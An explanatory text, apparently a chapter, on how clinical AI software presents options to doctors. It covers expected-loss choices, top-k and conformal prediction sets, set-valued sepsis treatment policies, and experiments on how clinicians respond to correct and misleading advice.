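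Small errors in a score can change the choice when the options have similar expected losses. For the stable patient, ceftriaxone's expected loss is only one point lower than that of meropenem or gentamicin. If its true chance of working were 0.82 instead of 0.86, its expected loss would be 20 and it would no longer be the best choice, even though the order of the scores would be the same. The choice for the deteriorating patient is much less sensitive to such errors. Meropenem would still have the lowest expected loss if its true chance of working were 0.94 instead of 0.98.

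## Which options get onto the list

An expected-loss calculation can only compare the drugs on the screen. If the software had left out ceftriaxone, the stable patient's doctor would have weighed meropenem against gentamicin and might never have considered the best choice. Designers therefore need a rule for which options to show. They can fix the number of options, let it vary so that a chosen percentage of lists contain the right answer, or show every treatment whose expected result is close enough to the best.

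### Lists of a fixed length

A top-k list always shows the model's k highest-ranked options, so it needs only the ranking. The designer chooses k but not the coverage, which depends on the model and the task. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) used top-3 lists for three tasks outside medicine.

| Task | First choice right | Right answer in the top three |
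|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photographs | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| Naming the emotion in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 94.4% |
| Classifying names in sentences | 91.1% | 98.3% |

Adding two more options raised coverage by 27 percentage points for emotions but only 7 for names.

A list of fixed length also suits few patients. If a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.97, the other two diagnoses on a top-3 list add little. If it gives five diagnoses 0.2 each, the list leaves out two that are as likely as the three it includes. A doctor can see both problems if the list shows scores. If the three scores are accurate and add up to 0.60, the doctor can work out that there is a 40% chance of some other disease. This doesn't work for treatments, because their scores need not add up to 1.

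### How a conformal prediction set works

Conformal prediction varies the length of the list to reach a coverage that the developer chooses in advance. Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of ten skin diseases, and the developer wants 90% coverage, meaning that the list includes the right disease for 90% of patients. The developer needs cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training, say 99 of them.

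1. For each of the 99 cases, the developer calculates a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 0.70, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model did badly.
2. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, rounding up if the result is not a whole number. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.88.
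3. For a new patient, the software shows every diagnosis for which 1 − p is at most 0.88, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12.

A patient with a rash then gets a list of three.

| Diagnosis | Probability | 1 − p | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.31 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Fungal infection | 0.15 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Skin lymphoma | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

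A patient with probabilities of 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01 would get a list of one.

This works if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 cases. The score for the patient's true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the scores from those cases. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list.

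This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model reaches the same coverage with longer lists. For example, a model that gave all ten diseases a probability of 0.10 for every patient would always list all ten.

Higher coverage also makes the lists longer, as *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains. For 95% coverage, the developer would use the 95th smallest score. If that were 0.93, the list would include any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.07, which would add lymphoma.

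At 90%, the method leaves out the most dangerous of the four diagnoses because the cut-off doesn't account for harm. A developer who worries about missing a cancer could require a lower probability for listing it than for listing the other diagnoses. Adding a diagnosis cannot lower coverage, so the guarantee still holds.

### An average over patients

The 90% is an average over patients. Like calibration, it can hold overall but fail for a particular group.

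The problem is even clearer for individuals. Suppose another patient has two possible diagnoses with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.14, and eight others with a probability of 0.07 each. Only the first two pass the cut-off of 0.12, so if the probabilities are accurate, the list omits the right diagnosis for 56% of patients like this one. The list is also shorter than the one for the patient with the rash, although this patient's diagnosis is much less certain.

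Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual without making assumptions about the data. They complain that some researchers nevertheless describe conformal sets as a personalised measure of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* makes this mistake in an example where the 95% set for one patient contains diseases B and D, which it interprets as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them.

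Developers can use scores that adapt better to difficult cases. A common one adds up the probabilities from the most likely diagnosis down to the true one. But *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) found that an established method of this kind could still fail on hard cases. On 17,778 abdominal scan images, the method met its overall coverage target but listed two or more organs for only ten images. A radiologist would have seen a single answer for almost every image, including the hard ones, where coverage was too low.

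If developers know which groups matter, they can calculate a separate cut-off for each one. This gives every group the target coverage, but it needs enough held-out cases from each.

The guarantee is also an average over the held-out cases that the developer happened to collect. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested how much this matters using a model that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the procedure with many sets of held-out images. With ten images per set, 19% of the cut-offs gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

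Ten cases are too few because the cut-off is then the highest of the ten scores, which is too low if all ten cases happen to be easy. For the 99 cases in the skin example, the same theory gives about a 6% chance that the true coverage is below 85%. A hospital normally sets the cut-off once and then uses it for thousands of patients, so a poorly set cut-off affects all of them. The hospital can reduce this risk by using several hundred cases that resemble its own patients. Cases from another hospital, with different diseases or equipment, may give the wrong cut-off however many there are.

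### Treatments with several acceptable answers

Conformal prediction needs a true label for each held-out case. For a diagnosis, the label is the disease the patient turned out to have. If a developer used past prescriptions as the labels for treatments, coverage would measure how often the list included the treatment that was prescribed, rather than how often it included a good one. Scores learned from prescriptions also reflect past practice in this way.

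Better labels do not fully solve the problem. Suppose experts agree that drugs A and B are acceptable for a patient but C and D are not. "Containing the right answer" could then mean three different things.

| List | Includes an acceptable drug | Includes every acceptable drug | Includes only acceptable drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, C | Yes | No | No |
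| A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes | No |

When only one diagnosis can be right, doctors know that the others on the list are wrong. But they may reasonably assume they could prescribe any drug on a list of treatments. The last column therefore matters much more for treatments, and ordinary coverage does not measure it.

A similar problem can arise in diagnosis when experts disagree. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for abnormal cervical cells with the sets of labels several experts chose for the same images. The conformal sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

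Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, proposed a rule for treatments. Their software learns a set-valued policy, which assigns one or more actions to each patient state rather than the usual one. The rule keeps the best action and any that are nearly as good. Suppose four treatments have values of 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.60, and the tolerance is 5%. The cut-off is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the list contains the first two.

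The tolerance is a percentage of the best value because a fixed margin would be too wide for very sick patients, whose best values are low. A margin of 0.04 is 5% of a best value of 0.80 but 20% of a best value of 0.20.

The rule is harder to apply when doctors make a series of decisions, as in sepsis. The usual way to value an action assumes that every later decision will be the best one. But if the software offers slightly worse options each time, a doctor might choose them each time, and the losses can build up. Tang and colleagues used up to 72 hours of records per patient, divided into four-hour blocks, or up to 18 decisions. A 5% loss at each of 18 decisions could leave about 40% of the best value (0.95¹⁸).

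Tang and colleagues therefore define the value of a list by its worst action:

V(s) = min Q(s, a), over every action a on the list for state s

Here Q(s, a) is the expected result of action a if the doctor also picks the worst action on every later list. A policy meets the tolerance ζ if, in every state,

V(s) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

where V* is the value of always taking the best action. With a tolerance of 5%, the doctor can choose freely from every list and the expected result will still be at least 95% of the best possible.

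Their algorithm estimates these values from patient records and keeps each action that meets the tolerance. They prove that it finds a unique answer if patients never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. Neither condition holds in sepsis, because patients can relapse and the researchers scored death as −100. They therefore had to rely on how well the algorithm worked in practice.

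They tested it on 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, using a version of the AI Clinician's task. With a 5% tolerance, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable combination of fluid and vasopressor doses. Healthier patients tended to have more options than sicker ones, and most of the combinations that appeared together had similar doses.

Choosing from these lists had an estimated value of 84.3 by one method and 89.7 by another, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for always taking the best action. The treatment patients actually received scored 73.1. These estimates reweight the records of past patients, as the AI Clinician's did, so they are just as uncertain.

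Doctors have reason to be cautious because, for some patients, the software rated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to no treatment. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that their outcomes were similar either way, but confounding could also explain the result.

Setting the tolerance is also a value judgement. If 0.80 and 0.78 are chances of survival, choosing the second treatment means two more deaths per 100 patients. Few doctors would call the two treatments equivalent unless the second had a large advantage in some other respect.

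When a list shows two treatments within the tolerance, either should be fine, and the doctor can ask which the patient prefers. A conformal set of two diagnoses is different because at most one is usually right, and the doctor may need another test to find out which. Designers should make clear on the screen which kind of list they are showing.

The tolerance also does not account for error in the estimated values. If each estimate could easily be wrong by 0.05, the treatment at 0.74 might be the best of the four, but the list would leave it out.

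### Experiments with people

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested conformal sets on models that classify cancers. When a model's first choice was wrong, the set still included the right label 79.7% of the time, though this benefits the patient only if the doctor then picks that label. The 79.7% rate follows largely from the coverage target. If the first choice is right in 60 of 100 cases and the sets include the right label in 90, they must include it in 30 of the 40 cases where the first choice is wrong, or 75%.

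Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested whether people do this. They recruited 450 members of the public and randomly assigned each to one of the three tasks, with either no help, a top-3 list or a conformal set. Both kinds of list came from the same model and had about the same coverage. Participants knew the coverage but did not see scores or a ranking. The researchers showed each photograph for only 0.22 seconds to make it harder to classify.

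People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown top-3 lists on all three tasks, with p-values from 0.0008 to 0.02. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people shown top-3 lists. Top-3 lists helped less reliably, and for photographs their advantage over no help could have been due to chance.

The advantage seems to come from the shorter lists. The conformal sets contained 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, depending on the task. With a less well-tuned method on the emotion task, the average rose from 2.5 to 2.8 labels and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Conformal sets helped most when they contained only one label and so worked like a single recommendation.

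The experiment had no group that always saw a single recommendation, but on two of the three tasks the model's first choice was more accurate than the people using its lists. On the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time. Its sets included the right answer in about 92% of cases, so people needed to pick correctly from about 73% of those sets to match it. They did so for at most 64%. Conformal sets were better than top-3 lists in this experiment, but a single recommendation might have been better than both.

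Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked whether people should be allowed to choose an answer outside the set of options shown. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted photographs into 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and give a different answer. People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage target the researchers considered competitive.

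The model was right 84.8% of the time, while people without help were right only 76.0% of the time, so people who rejected the set probably often rejected a right answer.

But the strict version also forces some people into mistakes, because someone who would have chosen the right answer alone cannot choose it if the set leaves it out. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to keep such harm below a chosen rate, and reports a trade-off between reducing it and improving average accuracy.

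The strict version is a poor model for medicine. Doctors often have information that the software lacks, whereas the participants had no information about the photographs that the model lacked. Software that prevented a doctor from choosing another diagnosis would also no longer be decision support, because it would take away part of the decision.

### Unequal benefits

Conformal sets can help with some groups of cases more than others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, asked 600 people to identify occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some saw ordinary conformal sets, and others saw sets with a separate cut-off for each group that gave every group about the same coverage. Many researchers consider equal coverage the fair choice.

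The table shows the results for photographs of younger and older people. The figures are changes in the odds of a correct answer, compared with participants who had no help.

| Age of the person in the photograph | Ordinary sets | Sets with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | +34% | +37% |
| Older | +8% | −9% |

Equal coverage widened the gap between groups. The model was less accurate for photographs of older people, so their lists had to be longer to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are less helpful. The largest difference in average list length among the four age groups rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16. The results for older people could be due to chance, but equal coverage also widened the gap on the other two tasks.

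Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving each group lists of similar length. This is sensible if the aim is to help people equally on average, but the right answer will then be missing more often for the group whose cases the model predicts less accurately. Missing a cancer may be much worse than spending an extra minute on a long list, so hospitals should measure how often the list includes the right answer and how accurate the final decisions are for each group.

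All of these experiments used members of the public. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022), a review of conformal prediction in medicine, found 14 papers, most written without input from practising clinicians. Later projects have not necessarily closed this gap. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) lists a randomised trial with radiologists as future work. The 2026 papers on cancer types and abdominal scans report how often the sets contain the right label, but this cannot show what a doctor would do with them.

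### What to do with a set

Hullman and colleagues argue that there is no single best way to use a prediction set. With calibrated probabilities, a doctor who has no other information can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. A set without probabilities does not show which of its items are more likely, so doctors have to make their own assumptions.

For the patient with the rash, a steroid cream would help if the cause is eczema or psoriasis but could make a fungal infection worse. Suppose that using the cream on a fungal infection does 100 units of harm, and that delaying treatment to test a skin scraping does 20. Four doctors could then reason as follows.

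| What the doctor uses | Assumed chance of fungal infection | Harm from treating now | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities, if calibrated | 15% | 15 | Treat now |
| The set, treating its three diagnoses as equally likely | 33% | 33 | Test first |
| The set and the doctor's own experience | 5% | 5 | Treat now |
| The set, preparing for the worst diagnosis on it | Not needed | 100 | Test first |

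The third doctor believes that 5% of such rashes are fungal and that 85% are one of the three diseases in the set. Hullman and colleagues describe how such a person might combine these beliefs with the 90% coverage by calculating 0.05/0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.05. The calculation wrongly assumes that the 90% applies to this particular set, but it seems a natural way to think.

Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the fourth doctor's approach is the best strategy for someone who knows only the set and its coverage and wants to limit the worst case. They think this may be reasonable in some medical decisions. But a doctor who always prepared for the worst item in the set would order many tests, especially if the sets were long.

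A set is more useful when the doctor only needs to know whether a dangerous disease is still possible and does not have to decide which item is right. Hullman and colleagues describe interviews by Lu and colleagues in which clinicians said they might use sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. For these uses, the set must have high coverage for the dangerous disease itself, and high average coverage across all diseases does not guarantee this.

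Even calibrated probabilities don't account for information the model was not given, such as that the patient's cat has ringworm, a fungal infection. But the doctor can adjust the 15% upwards, whereas the set provides no probability to adjust.

Designers could show the probabilities beside the items in the set. This would work well if the probabilities were accurate, but then the doctor would have less need for the coverage guarantee. If they are inaccurate, showing them brings back the problem conformal prediction avoids. Conformal sets are therefore most valuable when developers cannot calibrate the individual probabilities well. This is common when there are many possible diagnoses, because calibrating them all takes far more data than finding one cut-off.

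### Options that never reach the screen

No rule can list a disease that the model never learned. Suppose 5% of the patients at a skin clinic have something other than the ten diseases in the model. Even if the list includes the right diagnosis for 90% of the other patients, it does so for only 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of all patients. The developer would not notice this if every held-out case had one of the ten diseases. The doctor would not notice it either, because the model's probabilities still add up to 1 and the list looks normal.

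Developers can also lose options by merging categories. The study of cervical cells combined two categories of mild abnormality, one of which is for cells of uncertain significance. A model trained this way cannot show a doctor which of the two is more likely.

Treatments are often missing from the list because too few patients received them. Tang and colleagues excluded any combination of doses that doctors had used fewer than five times in a given patient state. This is a sensible safeguard, like the one in the diabetes dashboard, but it means the list can never include a good treatment that doctors rarely try. It also cannot include a drug released after the records ended. Designers can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by naming the excluded treatments without a score, as Aifred's antidepressant software does.

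A conformal set can also be empty. If the skin model gave each of the ten diseases a probability of 0.10 for one patient, none would reach the cut-off of 0.12. The doctor might take a blank screen to mean that the patient is healthy or that the software has crashed. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let participants choose from all the categories when a set was empty, even in the strict version. In a clinic, the software could display a message that no diagnosis stands out and suggest further tests.

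Doctors can't rely on an empty set to warn them of a disease the model has never seen, because the model may be confident in a wrong diagnosis and list only that one.

A set may contain too many diagnoses to be useful. Cutting it to the first three would make it easier to read but less likely to include the correct diagnosis, so the software should no longer claim 90% coverage. It would be better to say that the model cannot narrow down the diagnosis, or to group the diseases into broader categories, such as infections and cancers, if the next step is the same for every disease in a group.

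Some designers add an entry such as "none of these", but such entries can mean different things. In the lenient experiment, people could choose "Other" to reject the list, and that option had no probability attached. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness*, "Indeterminate" was one of the labels the model could predict. One patient's set contained two subtypes of breast cancer and "Indeterminate", which the paper interprets as a prompt for further tests of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of drugs. "Indeterminate" is useful in this way, but it does not mean that the patient might have a subtype the model never learned.

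A model could learn a general "other disease" category from patients with various rare conditions. The category's probability would be reliable only for conditions similar to those in the training data, so a patient with a new disease could still get a low "other disease" score.

A simpler approach is to tell doctors how often the list lacks the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues told their participants the coverage, which is how often the set contains the right answer, and those given conformal sets chose from the set about as often as the coverage suggested they should. On the emotion task, the stated coverage was 92% and people chose from the set 92% of the time. This suggests that people can take a miss rate into account, but they also need to reject the lists that lack the right answer. Someone who rejected 8% of the sets at random would match the coverage, but nearly all the sets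 they rejected would contain the right answer.

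## How clinicians respond to right and wrong advice in each format

The prediction-set experiments tested members of the public, and the Shared CAIRE consultations mainly recorded which kinds of software doctors liked. To compare formats properly, researchers need to show clinicians the same model's output in each format, include some wrong advice, and check the clinicians' answers.

Sivaraman and colleagues came close to this in their 2026 sepsis experiment. They randomly assigned physicians to the three displays and used the model's predicted risk of death to choose the options to consider and to avoid. Each physician made decisions about four to six cases, and the software randomly picked one of them to show without advice.

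The short list did no better than the single recommendation, so the experiment does not support the FDA's earlier view that a list makes automation bias less likely. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so a modest benefit is still possible.

### Different displays of the same skin-cancer model

An older experiment, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), compared a wider range of displays. The researchers trained a neural network to sort magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. The 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners. Working in batches of 28 photographs, they diagnosed each one without help, then saw one of four displays and could change their answer.

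| Display | Effect on accuracy | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| The model's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar photographs with known diagnoses | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often 511 earlier participants had chosen each diagnosis | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

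The first display, a scored list, was clearly the best of the three that used the model, but none of the others was a single recommendation. A malignancy score of 84% suggests that the lesion is one of the three malignant types without indicating which, so participants could not answer the question they faced from the score alone. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the score might suit a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Participants shown similar photographs had to work out the diagnosis themselves, and over time they tended to ignore the photographs.

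A single recommendation might have worked as well as the list. The model's average accuracy across the seven diagnoses was 77.7% on the test photographs, and each batch contained four photographs of each diagnosis. Someone who always copied the model's first choice would therefore have been right about as often as the participants who saw all seven scores. Tschandl and colleagues got 81.0% from people and the model together, compared with 76.9% from the model alone, but only by pooling many people's answers for each photograph, which a doctor in a clinic cannot do.

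The scores affected when participants changed their diagnoses. Nearly all changes were to the model's first choice. Participants who initially disagreed with that choice typically kept their own diagnosis only if the model ranked it second or third, and they switched more often when the model scored its first choice far above theirs. This was sensible, and a single recommendation would not have shown them the difference in scores.

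In a smaller test, eight dermatologists and three trainees reviewed photographs of their own former patients without knowing that they had treated them. With the seven scores, they diagnosed correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% when they had seen the patients in person. They also switched from removing to monitoring 7 of 45 benign lesions. That could spare patients unnecessary surgery, but doctors may be more willing to leave a lesion alone when a mistake can't harm a real patient.

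### When the top score is wrong

Tschandl and colleagues then tested misleading scores on 155 participants. For some photographs that the model had classified correctly, they rearranged the scores so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. With the model's real scores, the participants' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points. With the misleading scores, it fell by a median of 6.3 points. The misleading scores affected participants at every level of experience.

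The display always showed all seven diagnoses, so the right one was on the screen even in the misleading cases. A list that includes the right answer can therefore still lead doctors away from it. This test used only the scored list, so it could not show whether a wrong single recommendation would have done more harm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on responses to single recommendations. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious it looks. They saw one suggested category per mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

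| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops of 37 to 60 points are not directly comparable to the 6-point loss in the skin experiment, which measures the change from working without help. The comparable figure for skin lesions is the roughly 16-point gap between real and misleading scores. The smaller gap might mean that a scored list does less harm when it is wrong. But the tasks were different, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they may have relied on the software because of its record rather than its format.

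### A highlighted drug on a list of five

In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, the screen highlighted one recommended drug and also showed a scored list of the top five. Each drug had a "stability" score, the predicted chance that the patient would still be taking it after three months, and a "dropout" score, the predicted risk that the patient would stop taking it. The researchers made up the scores and recommendations instead of using a real model.

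Each of the 220 clinicians, 195 of whom worked in psychiatry, saw 17 scenarios based on five written cases. Five scenarios came with no advice, eight came with a recommendation for a drug that the experts considered one of the best for that patient, and four came with a recommendation for one of the worst. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The researchers changed only the top drug in the bad recommendations, so the other four drugs on the list were still reasonable choices.

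The clinicians scored 1 for choosing one of the best drugs, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

| Advice | Average score | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.357 | 3.67 |
| Right | 0.384 | 3.65 |
| Wrong | 0.299 | 3.62 |

The small gain from right advice could easily be due to chance, but the loss from wrong advice was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Clinicians were about equally confident in all three situations, so those misled by the advice had little sense that anything was wrong.

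Under-reliance was a bigger problem in this experiment than over-reliance. A clinician who always followed the highlighted drug would have had an average score of 0.667, but clinicians with advice averaged 0.356. Right advice raised their score by 0.027, or 4% of the possible gain of 0.643, while wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, or 16% of the possible loss of 0.357.

One possible reason is that Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn whether to trust the software. The radiologists in the mammography experiment, by contrast, had ten correct suggestions by which to judge it. This difference may have mattered more than the list. Jacobs and colleagues did not show anyone the highlighted drug without the list or the list without a highlight, so their results cannot separate the effect of the highlight from that of the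 list.

Some screens gave no reason for the recommendation, and others cited the patient's billing codes, highlighted four facts from the patient's history or gave a prescribing rule of thumb. None of these explanations made clinicians significantly more accurate when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians scored lowest (0.262) with the four-fact version. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on testing language models, summarises a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

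The participants' backgrounds make the results harder to interpret. Those who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% of those who were "extremely familiar" with it. But people who were more familiar with it tended to rate the recommendations as more useful. The researchers recruited participants through social media over two days and gave each a $20 gift card, so some may have answered carelessly.

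### Following part of a recommendation

In a 2023 study of the AI Clinician, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four sepsis patients from past records. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a written recommendation for fluids and vasopressors. For the third, they also saw a chart of the variables that had most affected how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a bar chart that ranked five possible treatments by the model's score and used colour to show how often past clinicians had chosen each one.

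The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what most doctors had done. Nobody knows which treatment would have been best for these patients, so the study cannot separate responses to right advice from responses to wrong advice.

Clinicians chose the same overall plan as the AI about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33% when they could not see its recommendation. The chart of alternatives made no clear difference to how often they agreed with the AI. When they could see the recommendation, they chose what most of the senior doctors had chosen without AI 50% of the time, compared with 63% when they could not. Of the 36 decisions with AI that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI. Neither difference between seeing and not seeing the recommendation was statistically significant, but together they suggest that advice can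 move clinicians away from the usual treatment without persuading them to accept the recommended one.

The recordings help to explain this. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the AI |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed, changed or delayed parts of the advice |
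| Consider | 3 | Either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Negotiation was the most common response. One clinician agreed to start vasopressors but added fluids after noticing that the patient had received none. Another accepted the amount of fluid the model recommended because the clinician would also have chosen to give fluids. Counting accepted and rejected recommendations would miss most of this behaviour.

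The chart of alternatives changed some minds. One clinician planned to restart vasopressors but saw that few others had done so and gave fluids instead. It is unclear whether this favours scored lists, since the clinician was responding partly to what was popular. Another participant was "highly suspect of what other people do" and did not want to practise medicine that way.

Clinicians also rated the cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale with the chart of alternatives than without AI. The extra options may have made them think about more possibilities. But everyone saw the conditions in the same order, with the chart last, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the task could also have affected the ratings.

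### Diagnostic lists that include or omit the answer

Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested what happens when a list lacks the right diagnosis. They gave 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital 16 written cases, each based on a medical history that software had collected from a real patient. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw the software's top ten diagnoses. The researchers picked the cases so that the list included the right diagnosis in eight of them. Physicians had two minutes per case to write up to three diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if any of the three was right.

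| Cases | Correct with the list | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis on the list | 84.1% | 73.9% |
| Right diagnosis not on the list | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All | 57.4% | 56.3% |

(The paper gives 72.7% for the second figure in the first row, but its totals imply 73.9%.)

The list seems to have raised accuracy when it contained the right diagnosis and lowered it when it did not, which left almost no difference overall. Each cell in the first two rows has only 88 answers, so both effects could be due to chance. If they are real, a list like this improves accuracy on average when it includes the right diagnosis in more than about 44% of cases. If it included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases, it would raise accuracy by about 8 percentage points. But physicians who used such a reliable list every day might trust it more, which would increase the harm in the other 10%.

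Harada and colleagues also counted each kind of error among the physicians with the list. When the right diagnosis was on the list, the physicians left it out of their own three diagnoses 15.9% of the time. In 14.8% of all cases, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the list.

Physicians might have made some of those errors even without the list. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), a second paper on the same trial, reports that 70.2% of the diagnoses from physicians with the list matched an item on it, but so did 55.1% of the diagnoses from physicians who never saw it. The 15-point difference is a better estimate of the list's influence. This difference was about as large in the cases where the list lacked the right answer. The list also affected the physicians' third diagnosis more than their first, which suggests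 that many used it to add diagnoses after deciding what was most likely.

The same caution applies to records from real clinics. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw an AI's list of diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the top one in 60.9%. They therefore picked a lower-ranked diagnosis in almost a quarter of visits, which is good evidence that clinicians do not always treat the list as a single recommendation. But these figures do not show how often the clinicians were right, or how often they would have reached the same diagnosis without the list.

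### A language model as a source of diagnoses

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested AMIE, a language model that Google had adapted for diagnosis. Twenty clinicians worked on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two clinicians read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. Both then revised their lists. One could use search engines and medical references, and the other could use these and also question AMIE in a chat.

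| | Without help | With search | With AMIE | AMIE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis in the top ten | 33.6% | 44.5% | 51.8% | 59.1% |
| Right diagnosis first | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Cases where help added the right diagnosis | – | 37 | 73 | – |
| Cases where the right diagnosis disappeared | – | 12 | 11 | – |

Clinicians using AMIE listed the right diagnosis much more often than those using search, but they ranked it first hardly any more often. The benefit to a patient would depend on what the clinician did next, because a longer list of possibilities can lead to the right test but also to several unnecessary ones.

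AMIE's list lacked the right diagnosis in about 41% of cases, yet clinicians who used it dropped the right diagnosis no more often than those who used search. This result is more reassuring than the Japanese trial's. One reason may be that clinicians could list up to ten diagnoses, so they could add AMIE's suggestions without removing their own. The Japanese physicians could list only three, so a wrong suggestion could replace a right one, and a doctor who has to choose one treatment has even less room.

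The comparison also slightly favors AMIE, because clinicians listed more diagnoses with it (7.6 on average, compared with 6.9 with search). On the other hand, AMIE received only the text of each case, while the clinicians also had the images and tables.

### Forecasts that changed estimates but not decisions

There is much less experimental evidence on forecasts. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 US oncologists estimated how long three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then saw a forecast from an imaginary algorithm and could revise their estimates. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of the figure from an established prognostic index, which the researchers had updated for newer treatments. Without the forecast, 54.9% of estimates were accurate.

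| Form of the forecast | Change in accurate estimates |
|---|---|
| A range of months, such as "18 to 24 months" | +27.4 points |
| A comparison with the doctor's other patients, such as "a poor prognosis" | +2.0 points |
| Both | +33.4 points |

The range of months was always centred on the answer that counted as correct, so an oncologist could be accurate just by copying it. The experiment therefore shows that oncologists accept a numerical forecast, but it did not test whether they would notice a wrong one.

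The oncologists also said whether they would refer each patient to palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms, and whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for future care. The forecasts changed the rates of these recommendations by only about one percentage point. This may be a weakness of forecasts, since clinicians can learn from them without changing their plans. But strong evidence already supported offering both kinds of care early to patients with this disease, so a more accurate survival estimate did not necessarily call for a different decision. The forecasts also did not compare treatments, which is what Lawton and colleagues want such software to do.

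### Experience and confidence

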